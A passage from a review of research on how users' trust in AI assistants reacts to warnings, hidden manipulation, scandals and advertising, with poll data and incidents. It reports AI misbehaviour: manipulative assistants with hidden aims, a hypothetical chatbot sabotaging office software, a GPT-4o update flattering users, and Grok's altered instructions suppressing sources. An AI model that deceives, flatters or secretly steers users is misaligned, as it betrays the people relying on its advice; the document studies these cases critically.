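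The experiment in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) complicates this finding. People who read notices about the risks of using language models for health information rated their trust in the models at 2.73 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.13 for people who did not. A notice alone therefore lowered trust by the equivalent of 10 points on a 100-point scale. The subject may explain part of the difference between the two experiments, since a medical mistake can do more damage than a one-sided argument about housing policy. The questions may matter too, because asking about trust in health information straight after a notice about its risks invites a lower answer than asking about AI in general after a conversation.

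A warning halved the effect of political persuasion, did not reduce the effect of biased sentence completions, and made at most a modest difference to which books people chose. In the book experiment, the warning and labels removed about 15% of persuasion's effect relative to the search page, and probably no more than about 40%.

Part of the explanation may be what people stood to lose. Orchinik and Rand's model usually argued against a view the participant already held, so a warning gave her a reason to defend it. The sponsored books were picked at random from those that matched the shopper's request, and she had no favourite to defend. She lost little by taking the one the chatbot promoted, and many shoppers who understood the label may have taken it for that reason. A label might have more effect on the runner if the sponsor's shoe were $30 more expensive or the wrong width. The sentence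 completions differ in another way, because the writers produced the biased sentences themselves and had nobody to argue with.

Warnings can also make people resist good information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT in December 2025 and January 2026. All of them held a view that most academic economists reject, and ChatGPT had instructions to change their minds while staying truthful. Some had first read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. This warning made ChatGPT less persuasive and, if ChatGPT was right about the economics, left them further from the truth than they would otherwise have been.

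### Following advice from an assistant people distrust

People who notice that an assistant is unreliable don't always stop listening to it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants used assistants of varying accuracy and learned from feedback as they went. When they disagreed with the least accurate assistant, it persuaded them 56% of the time on the first question and 35% on the fourth. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 and judged fairly accurately how often it was wrong. Yet on a final question it persuaded 61% of those who disagreed with it, more than chance would explain. The rise from 35% suggests that something about the final question made people more willing to listen, perhaps that they found it hard to answer on their own.

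These participants had learned that an assistant was often wrong, not that someone had paid it. But Smith and colleagues found a similar gap with a manipulative assistant. Their flags lowered trust in its good intentions by 1.5 points out of 7, but plans to act on its advice by only 1.0.

People often didn't push back against the assistant even after reading warning flags. Smith and colleagues sorted all 1,927 messages that participants with flags sent to the assistant, and found no resistance in about 40% of them. This figure includes messages sent before the first flag appeared, so it overstates how often people ignored the flags. Those who did push back mostly disputed the advice or asked for something more specific. Fewer than one message in twenty challenged the assistant's motives. People who made more of these challenges didn't reliably end up further from the assistant's goal, although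 their beliefs moved less overall.

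## Whether distrust of one assistant spreads to others

Participants in Smith and colleagues' experiment talked to only one manipulative assistant, but after learning about its hidden aim they also thought less of AI assistants in general. Their belief that assistants give useful and competent advice fell by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and their belief in assistants' honesty fell further. Apparently, people who catch one assistant serving somebody else come to doubt assistants' motives more than their skill.

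Asking users how much they trust assistants in general is a poor test of whether distrust spreads, because their answers also cover the assistant that manipulated them. Suppose a user knows five assistants and trusts each 80 points out of 100. If she lowers her trust in one to 30, her average falls to 70, although she thinks no worse of the other four. It would be better to ask her about a particular rival, or record whether she keeps using it.

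If distrust of one assistant spreads to others, honest companies lose trust too, and users may turn down good advice. If it doesn't, users can punish a manipulative company by moving to a rival, which gives every company a reason not to manipulate them.

### When one algorithm fails

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports the largest set of experiments on this question, 13 preregistered studies of government algorithms with 3,724 people. In the first study, 205 people read a news story, adapted from a real case, about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had calculated the new hours, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get such calculations wrong in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm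 and 4.84 for the person.

The gap was about the same in a nationally representative sample of Americans and among people who worked or had trained in computing. In a later study, people who did well on a 16-question test about AI generalised from an algorithm's failure about as much as people who did badly.

Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see AI systems as a group of outsiders, and tend to see outsiders as alike. When they asked 502 participants how similar the algorithms doing this kind of work were to each other, the average rating was 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for humans doing the same work. In their statistical model, this difference accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected failures. But participants rated similarity after predicting the second failure, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their predictions.

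A further experiment gives stronger support, because it changed how similar the algorithms seemed. Some of its 403 participants read a notice saying that states hired different contractors, whose algorithms had very little in common. This lowered the expected failure of the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a human official. If participants had simply disliked algorithms, the notice should have made little difference. The notice was unusually blunt and came from researchers with nothing to sell, so an AI company that claims to differ from a disgraced rival would probably persuade fewer people.

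Human oversight also removed the gap. In a study of 304 people, the expected failure was 5.39 for an algorithm deciding alone, 4.60 for a person, and 4.30 for an algorithm that made a first calculation for a person who then decided. An AI company probably couldn't use this finding, because nobody there reads each shopping recommendation before it goes out. The runner makes the final decision, but she can't check what shaped the advice.

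None of the experiments that Longoni and colleagues describe in detail included a group that read about no failure. The results therefore show that people expected more failures from the second algorithm than from the second person, but not how much the news raised either expectation. Some of the gap may have existed before anyone read the story. In several studies, the researchers tried to rule this out by telling all participants that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations were wrong, but this helps only if participants applied that figure equally to algorithms and people.

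The effect on what people said they would do was smaller than the headline suggests. After reading about an algorithm's failure in Michigan, people were less willing to apply for disability benefits in a state that used an algorithm. They averaged 3.15 on a scale where 7 meant unlikely to apply, compared with 2.63 for those who read about a person's failure. Both groups still leaned towards applying, presumably because they were imagining that they needed the money, so distrust can spread without stopping people from using something they find useful.

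The most relevant result for AI companies comes from a study comparing algorithms, people and brands. Its 299 participants read about a scandal over miscalculated unemployment benefits involving an algorithm, a person or a brand, then rated how likely another of the same kind was to fail. The average rating was 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. The ratings for people and brands did not differ reliably. Participants thought that people, rather than algorithms, had mostly made the brand's decisions.

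How far distrust spreads after a scandal may depend on whether people blame the algorithm or the company behind it. Readers are likely to suspect chatbots in general if they hear that one lied to shoppers, but to suspect the company's managers if they hear that a shoe manufacturer paid them. If Longoni and colleagues are right, a secret payment scheme might therefore spread less distrust than an accidental fault in a model, even though most people would consider the scheme worse. That would be a problem for the spillover view, which relies on users failing to tell companies apart.

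### When an AI does wrong on purpose

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) studied sabotage, which is closer to hidden manipulation than a wrong calculation is, because it involves a motive. In the first of two experiments, about 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant put malicious software on the company's equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, and colleagues got into trouble for poor work. In the other, the assistant installed ordinary software and did its job. Participants then rated how likely this assistant and others of the same kind were to do various wrong things.

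Sabotage by one chatbot led people to expect more wrongdoing from chatbot assistants in general (3.93 out of 7, up from 2.74). Sabotage by one person also raised the wrongdoing they expected from human assistants, from 2.67 to 3.49. The rise was larger for chatbots, but the difference could be due to chance.

The second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans instead of just assistants. When Ezal was an AI, sabotage raised the wrongdoing people expected from AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61. When Ezal was human, the figure for humans in general barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.15. Expected wrongdoing by the AI Ezal itself rose by 2.8 points, so the increase for AIs in general was about 40% as large.

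Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans. Another possible reason is that participants already expected a fair amount of wrongdoing from humans, so one more dishonest person would do little to change their view of people in general, while a scheming AI may have been new to many of them. Even after the sabotage, they expected less wrongdoing from AIs (3.61) than from humans. If this explanation is right, distrust should spread less between AI systems as people hear of more cases. The second experiment changed the name and the size of the group and also had everyone rate both humans and AIs, so it cannot show which of these three changes stopped the distrust from spreading among humans.

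In four experiments, Dai, Wang and colleagues (*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, 2026) found that people generalised more from an AI's error than from a comparable human error. They attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes, which is different from the belief that all AI systems are alike. A company could respond to the first belief by showing people how it had changed its assistant since the failure, but that wouldn't reassure someone who thinks every assistant has the same flaw.

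In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) designed an experiment in which people work with algorithms on several tasks. This is closer to real use than reading a story. Biswas and colleagues report that, in this line of work, poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. This seems to be because people lost confidence in how well humans and AI perform together.

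Nearly all of this evidence comes from written scenarios about errors or sabotage, in which the AI belongs to a government office or a workplace and nobody is selling anything. Participants usually gave their ratings within minutes of reading the story, about systems they had never used and had no reason to like. The runner may have used a rival assistant for a year and found it helpful, and that experience should have some effect on how much she trusts it after reading about a scandal elsewhere.

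Few of the studies measured whether people later used a rival assistant. A better experiment would have people shop with one assistant for a week and then tell half of them that a sponsor had been paying for its recommendations. The researchers would then offer everyone a second assistant from another company and count how often they used it and how often they checked its advice. They could also vary whether the second company sold advertising, to see whether people distinguish companies with the same motive from those without it.

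### When it is reasonable to distrust the others

Spillover can look like a prejudice, but it is often a sensible response to limited information. Suppose the runner doesn't know how common hidden manipulation is. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it is common, in which case 80% of assistants do it, and a 70% chance that it is rare, in which case 10% do. Before any scandal, the chance that a given assistant manipulates her is:

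0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

Then a newspaper catches one assistant doing it. That would be much more likely if manipulation were common, so the chance that it is common rises to 0.24 / 0.31, or about 77%. Her estimate for a second assistant, about which she has learned nothing directly, becomes:

0.77 × 0.8 + 0.23 × 0.1 ≈ 0.64

Her estimate has risen from 31% to about 64%, and her reasoning is sound. She doesn't have to assume that all AI systems are the same, only to be unsure whether they face the same incentives.

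Her estimate for the second assistant should depend heavily on what caused the manipulation. If it turns out that one dishonest engineer changed the first assistant's instructions for a bribe, and that nothing similar could easily happen elsewhere, her estimate can stay at 31%. If, after reading the story, she thinks it equally likely that the cause was peculiar to that company or that it reflects a problem across the industry, her estimate should be about halfway between the estimates for those two cases, at 48%.

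Some causes of manipulation affect more assistants than others do. A planted web page can mislead any assistant that searches the web, so a report about planted pages is a good reason to be wary of most of them. A secret deal with a shoe manufacturer is stronger evidence about companies that earn money from sellers than about those that rely on subscriptions.

How much she should reasonably change her mind also depends on what she believed before. If she was already 95% sure that manipulation was common, the scandal would raise her estimate for the second assistant only from about 77% to 80%. This may be why one dishonest human had so little effect in Manoli and colleagues' second experiment. An opinion poll could also find almost no spillover among cynics because they had little trust to begin with.

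Evidence that an assistant is honest also matters, though it rarely makes the news. Suppose the same investigation had cleared two other assistants, using a method that would have detected manipulation. The chance that manipulation is common would then be only about 14%, and the runner's estimate of the chance that a fourth assistant is manipulative would be about 20%. That is lower than the 31% she started with, despite the scandal. If the newspaper reported only the guilty company, her estimate for another assistant would be 64%.

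The calculation leaves out how companies respond. A scandal may frighten rivals into ending similar schemes, so their assistants could be safer in the month after the news than in the month before. Rivals may also learn to hide their schemes better, and users have little way to tell which has happened.

### Shared reputation as an incentive problem

When users can't tell assistants apart, honest companies may struggle to survive. The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that suits an average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and don't sell. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer even less, and in the worst case the trade collapses.

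Suppose, with invented figures, that an honest assistant is worth $20 a month to the runner and one that secretly steers her is worth $8. Half of all assistants are honest, but she can't tell which, so she would pay at most the average, $14. If an honest assistant costs $16 a month to run, its maker loses money and leaves the market. A dishonest maker can carry on because sponsors cover part of the cost. Once users realise that only dishonest assistants are left, they will pay no more than $8.

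Akerlof pointed out that markets have ways around this, including guarantees, brand names and licences. Brand names work when customers can connect a bad experience with the company that caused it, as a driver can when a car breaks down. The runner whose assistant steered her to an overpriced shoe may never find out that anything went wrong, so until somebody exposes the scheme, the assistant's brand protects her less than a carmaker's brand protects a driver.

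Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) explains how a group's bad reputation can last. In his model, outsiders have incomplete information about each member's past conduct, so they judge members partly by the group's record. Members of a distrusted group gain little from honesty, since outsiders won't believe in it, so they have less reason not to cheat than members of a respected group, who have a lot to lose. They stop trying to improve the group's reputation, and it stays bad. Newcomers inherit that reputation, so an honest company that launched an assistant after a major scandal would start out distrusted because of what other companies had done.

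Shared reputation also weakens the deterrent against manipulation. Suppose a secret deal would bring one company $50 million, and its exposure would cost $200 million in lost business. If the guilty company bore the whole loss, it would end up $150 million worse off. If users couldn't tell five companies apart and the loss fell on them equally, the guilty one would lose $40 million and still make $10 million overall, while its four rivals would lose $160 million between them.

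The expected loss also depends on how likely a company is to be caught. With a one in five chance of exposure, a company that bears the whole loss has an expected loss of only $40 million, so the deal would still look profitable. If the loss is shared with other companies, the guilty company's expected loss drops to $8 million. Honest companies therefore have a strong interest in getting cheats caught and in helping users tell honest companies from dishonest ones.

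### Scandals in other industries

The Volkswagen emissions scandal is a useful test of these theories. In September 2015, American regulators announced that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests but not in normal driving. Drivers could not have noticed this, much as users can't notice a secret payment. Rüdiger Bachmann, Gabriel Ehrlich and colleagues (2019), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, estimated that the scandal also reduced American sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, three other German brands. Some buyers switched from Volkswagen to these brands, but too few to offset the sales lost through damage to the brands' reputations.

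American buyers seem to have seen the culprit as a German carmaker, and so held the news against other German carmakers. The equivalent group for an AI assistant isn't obvious. After a scandal at OpenAI, people might distrust all chatbots, all American technology companies, or all assistants that carry advertisements, and each reaction would affect different rivals.

The buyers' suspicion in 2015 may have been partly a fair guess about an industry under the same pressure, not just guilt by association. In 2020 Daimler, which made Mercedes-Benz cars, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American allegations that it had cheated on diesel emissions too.

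Longoni and colleagues describe earlier work by the marketing researchers Michelle Roehm and Alice Tybout, who found that a scandal spreads to competitors when the company is typical of its category or when the scandal concerns something typical of the category. For example, a scandal about Burger King's hamburger meat could lower people's opinion of Wendy's. By this rule, a scandal involving ChatGPT should harm other assistants more than a scandal involving a little-known rival would, because many people think of ChatGPT when they think of an AI assistant. A scandal about dishonest advice should also spread, because honest advice is central to what every assistant offers.

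Wang and Laufer (2025), in *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*, apply similar reasoning to companies that use AI. In their model, a crisis spreads if it readily brings another company to mind and looks like a symptom of a wider problem. Companies come to mind together when they share an industry, a country, a type of organisation or a marketing message. An AI company that promotes itself as trustworthy may therefore suffer more when another company that makes the same claim turns out to be lying. A company that promotes itself as ad-free might suffer less from a scandal about advertising, but it would suffer more if another ad-free company were caught taking secret payments.

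Wang and Laufer's cases are plausible, but they are weaker evidence than the car sales. In 2023, for example, the magazine Sports Illustrated was criticized for publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, and journalists then scrutinized other media companies that used AI, such as BuzzFeed, but this doesn't show that those companies lost readers. Wang and Laufer also write that shares in the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox fell after a car run by their competitor Cruise was involved in a serious injury to a pedestrian. This can't be right as stated, because Waymo belongs to Alphabet and Zoox to Amazon, and neither had its own publicly traded shares. Wang and Laufer also chose crises that spread, so their list can't show how many did not.

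### Users who move to rivals

A scandal can also help competitors, because people who leave one assistant may want another. Many people already use more than one. The 170 active users surveyed for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) had used an average of 2.8 assistants in the previous six months. Someone who uses three can stop taking shopping advice from one without downloading anything or deleting an account. Their experience with the other two may also make them slower to assume that all three are dishonest.

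OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT is the closest thing to a test with real users, although the advertisements were labelled and so were not hidden manipulation. Anthropic mocked the decision in its Super Bowl commercials in February 2026. According to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*, the commercials raised Claude's daily users by 11%.

That was a real gain for Anthropic, but small compared with ChatGPT's audience. ChatGPT had 46.4% of the assistant market at the end of May and Claude had 10.3%, according to figures from the data company Sensor Tower reported by Fortune (2026) in June. Even at those shares, an 11% rise for Claude would equal about 2% of ChatGPT's users. Some of the new users probably came from assistants other than ChatGPT or had never used one before, and a Super Bowl commercial attracts customers whether or not it mentions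 a rival's conduct.

ChatGPT lost market share over this period, but the decline began too early for advertisements to explain it. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of daily users among seven leading chatbot apps in the United States fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026. OpenAI didn't announce the advertisements until the middle of January. Gemini gained the most, roughly doubling its share to 25%. It belongs to Google, which makes most of its money from advertising, so it would be an unlikely choice for people avoiding advertisements. Google also builds Gemini into Android phones and its search engine, which is a simpler explanation for its growth. In early February, Fortune (2026) reported that Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, had reached 15.2% of the market, up from 1.6% a year earlier, so users were spreading out across several assistants.

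Traffic between websites is just as hard to interpret. Claude received 2.1% of the visits people made when they left ChatGPT's site over six months, and 3.2% in the most recent thirty days, according to EMARKETER's *Inside the genAI traffic pattern that’s causing ChatGPT to lose out*. Some of these visitors may have been leaving ChatGPT for good, while others may have been asking both assistants the same question. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, 11 of the 14 people who had switched to Claude as their main assistant came from ChatGPT. But two thirds of all respondents had used ChatGPT, far more than had used any rival, so most switchers would have come from it whatever their reasons.

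ChatGPT also kept a larger share of its users than its competitors did. According to figures EMARKETER published around the beginning of March, its churn, the share of users who stop using an app over a given period, was 25%. Claude and Grok tied for the next lowest at 36%. Claude's churn had fallen by about 20 percentage points.

OpenAI could measure the effect of advertisements better than outsiders can. It shows them to users on its free and cheapest paid plans, but not to those on more expensive plans. It could survey both groups about their use of Claude and Gemini before and after the advertisements began. A larger rise in use of these rivals among people who saw advertisements would suggest that advertising had driven them there. The two groups differ in many other ways, so delaying the advertisements for a randomly chosen group of free users would be a better test.

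The clearest case of an AI company gaining from a rival's controversy involved a military contract, not advertising. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI replaced Anthropic in a Pentagon deal worth up to $200 million. Some users called for a boycott, and people uninstalled ChatGPT at three times the rate of a month earlier. Within days Claude was the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store, up from 42nd before the Super Bowl commercials (Fortune, 2026). This suggests that users did not judge AI companies as a group.

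Anthropic had an unusual advantage because anyone who read about the deal learned that the two companies had ended up on opposite sides of it. Some of Longoni and colleagues' participants similarly learned that the states' algorithms had little in common. A report that a shoe manufacturer had been secretly paying for one assistant's recommendations would probably not cover the others. The runner would have to find out for herself whether they took such payments too, and until then she would have reason to trust them somewhat less.

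## What happened to trust and use after advertising and manipulation became public

Public events can show how people respond to manipulation over several months, whereas experiments show their reactions only within an hour or so. In 2025, AI companies had to explain several episodes in which an assistant flattered people, followed instructions that users didn't know about, or seemed to advertise. On February 9, 2026, OpenAI began showing labelled advertisements in ChatGPT. No major AI company is known to have secretly taken payment for recommendations, so these are the closest available cases. There are some figures on trust for these cases and many more on use.

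### What people said before the advertisements arrived

In the best-known poll on the subject, Ipsos asked American adults about OpenAI's plans, and 63% agreed that advertisements would make them trust AI search results less (*AI skepticism is still high, and ads could hurt trust even more*). Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* breaks this down into 27% who agreed strongly and 36% somewhat, while 24% disagreed. EMARKETER's *Ads in AI Search Results Would Undermine Trust* (2026) gives the sample as 1,085 people and the margin of error as 3.6 points, so chance can't explain the majority.

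But these people were predicting how they would react to advertising. Ipsos questioned them on January 27 and 28, about two weeks before the first advertisement appeared, and only a little over half had ever used an AI search tool.

People also tend to agree with statements a pollster reads out, which may have pushed the figure up, but this probably wasn't the main reason it was high. When Ipsos asked whether advertisements would simplify shopping, 52% disagreed and 36% agreed, so respondents were willing to disagree.

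A bigger problem is that the poll doesn't show how much less people would trust the results. Someone whose trust would fall from 80 to 78 out of 100 counts the same as someone whose trust would fall to 20.

For *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, the consultancy Forrester polled 409 adults in the United States, Britain and Canada between February 6 and 9, and concluded that the vast majority would accept some advertisements in return for a free service. They cared about how easy the advertisements were to ignore, what happened to their personal data, and whether the answers stayed unbiased. The participants belonged to Forrester's own online panel and do not represent their countries. This finding is compatible with the Ipsos result, because a person can trust a free service less and still use it.

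### OpenAI's "no impact on consumer trust metrics"

On March 26, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" from its advertising test and said people rarely dismissed the advertisements. This report and the Ipsos poll that seems to contradict it could both be accurate, because Ipsos asked the general public to imagine advertisements, while OpenAI measured people who used ChatGPT and had mostly kept using it. OpenAI did not say what its metrics were, which groups it compared, or how long it followed them, so its statement means little.

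A trust metric could be a survey question, such as whether users believe ChatGPT's answers are unbiased. It could also be the share of answers that get a thumbs-up, or the share of users who return the next week. Only the survey question measures trust as a belief. A runner may give a shoe recommendation a thumbs-up because she likes the shoe, and she may return the next week for help with a cover letter.

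Low dismissal rates are also ambiguous, since people who don't look at an advertisement have no reason to dismiss it. Search Engine Journal mentions early reports from some advertisers that people clicked on about 0.91% of advertisements in ChatGPT, compared with an average of 6.4% for Google Search. If most users were ignoring the advertisements, they had little reason to change how much they trusted ChatGPT.

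Sample size matters too. Suppose 60% of users normally say they trust ChatGPT, and OpenAI surveys 1,000 people who see advertisements and 1,000 who don't. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of 4 points. With 100,000 people in each group, the gap from chance would be only about 0.4 points. "No impact" might therefore mean that OpenAI ruled out all but a tiny fall, or that its survey would have missed a moderate one. An average can also hide a strong reaction among a few people. If one user in ten noticed the advertisements and those users lost 20 points of trust, the average would fall by only 2.

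OpenAI could have compared users before and after February 9, but that would be risky because the test overlapped with calls for a boycott over its Pentagon contract. Comparing users who saw advertisements with free users randomly chosen to see none would avoid this problem. If the trust metrics didn't change even during the boycott calls, they may be too insensitive to detect the effect of a few labelled advertisements.

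OpenAI would also have to track people who left. Suppose 100 users rate their trust at 70 on average, and the ten most distrustful, who rate it at 20, leave because of the advertisements. Average trust among the remaining 90 rises to about 76. A survey of current users would then wrongly suggest that advertising had improved trust.

The result covers at most 45 days, from the start of the test to the statement. In that time OpenAI showed advertisements only to logged-in adults in the United States and kept them away from health, mental health and politics, where users might object to them most. The result is some evidence that introducing labelled advertisements cautiously did no immediate damage. It can't show how users would react after two years of heavier advertising, let alone to payments that OpenAI had hidden from them.

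### Use kept growing

ChatGPT use grew, whatever people told pollsters. It had 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 and 800 million in October, according to Dataconomy's *ChatGPT reaches 800M weekly active users* (2025). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) puts the figure at 900 million in late February 2026. *ChatGPT koristi više od 1,2 milijarde ljudi svake nedelje* (2026) ("More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week") reports that OpenAI announced at the end of September that ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion.

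| Date | ChatGPT's weekly users | Average growth per month since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | |
| October 2025 | 800 million | about 48 million |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million | about 21 million |
| End of September 2026 | more than 1.2 billion | at least 42 million |

Growth was slowest between October and February, before most users had seen an advertisement, and picked up afterwards. This is not evidence that people like advertisements, because other factors could explain the pattern. BNN Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had expected to reach a billion users sooner but faced more competition, and the company released new models throughout the year.

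Growth on this scale can also hide the loss of many users. From late February to the end of September, ChatGPT's audience grew by about 4% a month. If a scandal had driven away 4% of users in February, OpenAI would have lost 36 million people, and new users could have replaced them in about a month. Worldwide totals are an especially poor guide to the effect of the first weeks of advertising, because the advertisements appeared only in the United States.

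Paying for ChatGPT is a better sign of commitment than visiting it weekly. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report from early December that cites Bloomberg, says that ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying users. In February, OpenAI had reported more than 50 million individual subscribers. Some of the new customers may have paid to remove the advertisements, so their subscriptions could reflect irritation as much as trust.

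Advertisers were satisfied enough to keep buying. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that ChatGPT's advertising reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion within 200 days. With more than a billion weekly users, that is less than a dollar per user per year. Revenue per user who saw advertisements was higher, because many users paid for plans without them or lived in countries that didn't yet have them. Still, the figure suggests that most people saw little advertising, and the growth in use shows only that users tolerated that amount.

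American polls show much the same pattern as OpenAI's totals. In January 2026, Ipsos described use of AI tools as mostly flat since September. By August, Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* reported that 24% of Americans used such tools "often", up from 17% the previous autumn. The questions may not match exactly, but there is no sign that advertising put people off AI in general.

### Trust in chatbots and opinions about AI

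News stories often cite polls about AI as evidence of trust in chatbots, which can be misleading because many of the questions concern jobs, privacy or the future of society. For example, in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one. Chatbot users rated the effect on themselves much more favorably. Roughly 57% said chatbots helped how informed they were, and about 10% said chatbots hurt it.

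Adults under 30 were more likely than those aged 50 and over to expect AI to harm society (48% compared with 37%). Yet 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older people. This is the opposite of what we would expect if pessimism about AI kept people from using assistants.

Confidence in the companies is closer to the belief that an assistant serves its users. Pew asked the same question about it in 2024 and 2026, and both times 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The share of adults who use chatbots still rose from 33% to 49% over that period, although a change in the wording of that question may account for part of the increase. Pew finished its 2026 fieldwork two weeks after the first advertisements appeared, so the survey provides almost no evidence about their effect.

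Surveys of users find much more trust. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarises a survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. Across nine countries, 76% of people who used AI for advice trusted it, as did 75% of those who used it for factual questions. People who distrust AI advice mostly don't ask for it, so these figures were bound to be high. They also can't show whether anyone stopped asking because of advertisements.

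A year earlier, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) put trust in ChatGPT at 29% and in Gemini at 18%. The difference between the two reports does not establish a surge in trust, because the 2025 question was about named brands and seems to have gone to everyone, while the 2026 question was about particular uses and went to people who used AI in those ways.

Small differences in survey method can change a trust figure more than a year of news can. Simon reports that 72% of people who used AI for news trusted it, but The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* gives a figure of 44% from another Reuters Institute survey published in the same year. The surveys covered different countries and presumably worded the question differently. The 28-point gap between them is larger than any plausible effect of ChatGPT's advertisements, so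 only a poll that repeats the same question could detect that effect.

*Despite trust issues, consumer use of AI search grows*, in Chain Store Age, reports the closest thing to a repeated measure for shopping, a survey of 1,008 American consumers by the marketing agency Fractl. Seven in ten said they had used AI more for product searches over the past year. But only 54% found it more helpful than ordinary search, down from 82% in 2025, and the share who found it less helpful rose from 3% to 17%. Helpfulness is not the same as trust, and the sample was unusual because only 4% had never used AI for search. Some of the fall may also come from less enthusiastic people trying these tools for the first time. The survey is still the best polling evidence that people can think less of AI shopping advice while asking for more of it.

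### A flattering version of ChatGPT

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon posted answers in which it praised absurd business ideas and congratulated someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI explained on May 2 that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company had no test specifically for flattery. It promised to add one and to treat such problems as a reason to hold back a release.

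OpenAI removed the update quickly, so this was closer to a mistake than to hidden manipulation. It matters here mostly because, in the live comparison, users' reactions to individual answers had made a less trustworthy assistant look better than an honest one. A trust metric built from such reactions could be misleading about advertising in the same way.

The figures from before and after ChatGPT's faulty update are very weak evidence of its effect on trust or use. Dataconomy reports that ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 to nearly 700 million in August, but the update lasted only a few days, and many of those 700 million people had probably never used it. No pollster seems to have measured trust in ChatGPT just before and just after the update.

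### Changes to Grok's instructions

The Grok cases come closer to hidden manipulation, because somebody deliberately changed what the assistant would tell people. In February 2025, users who asked Grok for its instructions found one to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Musk owns xAI, which makes Grok. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that a new employee had made the change without approval, and xAI reversed it.

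In May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, require a review before employees could change them, and have staff monitor its answers around the clock.

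Users noticed the May change because the answers were so odd. People discovered the February change by reading the instructions, since an ordinary user who asked who spreads misinformation would have got a plausible answer with two names missing. The cases that become public are probably the clumsy ones, so they may be a poor guide to how people would react to manipulation done well.

Neither episode stopped Grok from growing. Its market share rose steeply in the year to early 2026, during which xAI also had to apologise for antisemitic posts by Grok. Users didn't necessarily trust it, since Grok is built into X, some people may have welcomed its politics, and others may have come to it for entertainment or pictures. Pew found that 8% of American adults used Grok in February 2026, but did not publish a comparable figure from before the incidents. Market share also can't show whether Grok's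 users stopped believing it on politics while still using it for other things, which would be more useful to know.

### Suggestions that looked like advertisements

In early December 2025, some ChatGPT users, including a subscriber to its $200-a-month plan, posted screenshots of what looked like advertisements. The subscriber had been discussing a podcast when ChatGPT suggested connecting the app of the exercise bike company Peloton. OpenAI staff replied that this was a suggestion for an app that works inside ChatGPT, and that nobody had paid for the suggestion. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said no advertising tests were running. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, conceded that anything that feels like an advertisement needs careful handling and that the company "fell short". OpenAI switched the suggestions off while it worked on making them more relevant.

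If OpenAI's account is right, users saw an advertisement where there was none, whereas most shoppers in the book experiment missed a real promotion. Users seem to judge by appearance, and an irrelevant brand name with a button next to it looks like an advertisement whether or not anyone paid for it. OpenAI's denial was also hard for outsiders to check, and six weeks later the company announced that real advertisements were coming. Anyone who had believed the screenshots probably felt vindicated, although the announcement was separate from the earlier incident.

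ChatGPT grew from 800 million to 900 million weekly users between October and late February, so the complaints evidently did not drive users away in large numbers. The complaints came when ChatGPT was growing most slowly, but it also faced strong competition from Gemini then. It is unclear how many people heard about the Peloton suggestion, or about the attempts to plant entries in assistants' memories that Microsoft exposed in February 2026. Those attempts are closer to hidden manipulation, but there is no public record of how users reacted to them.

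### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

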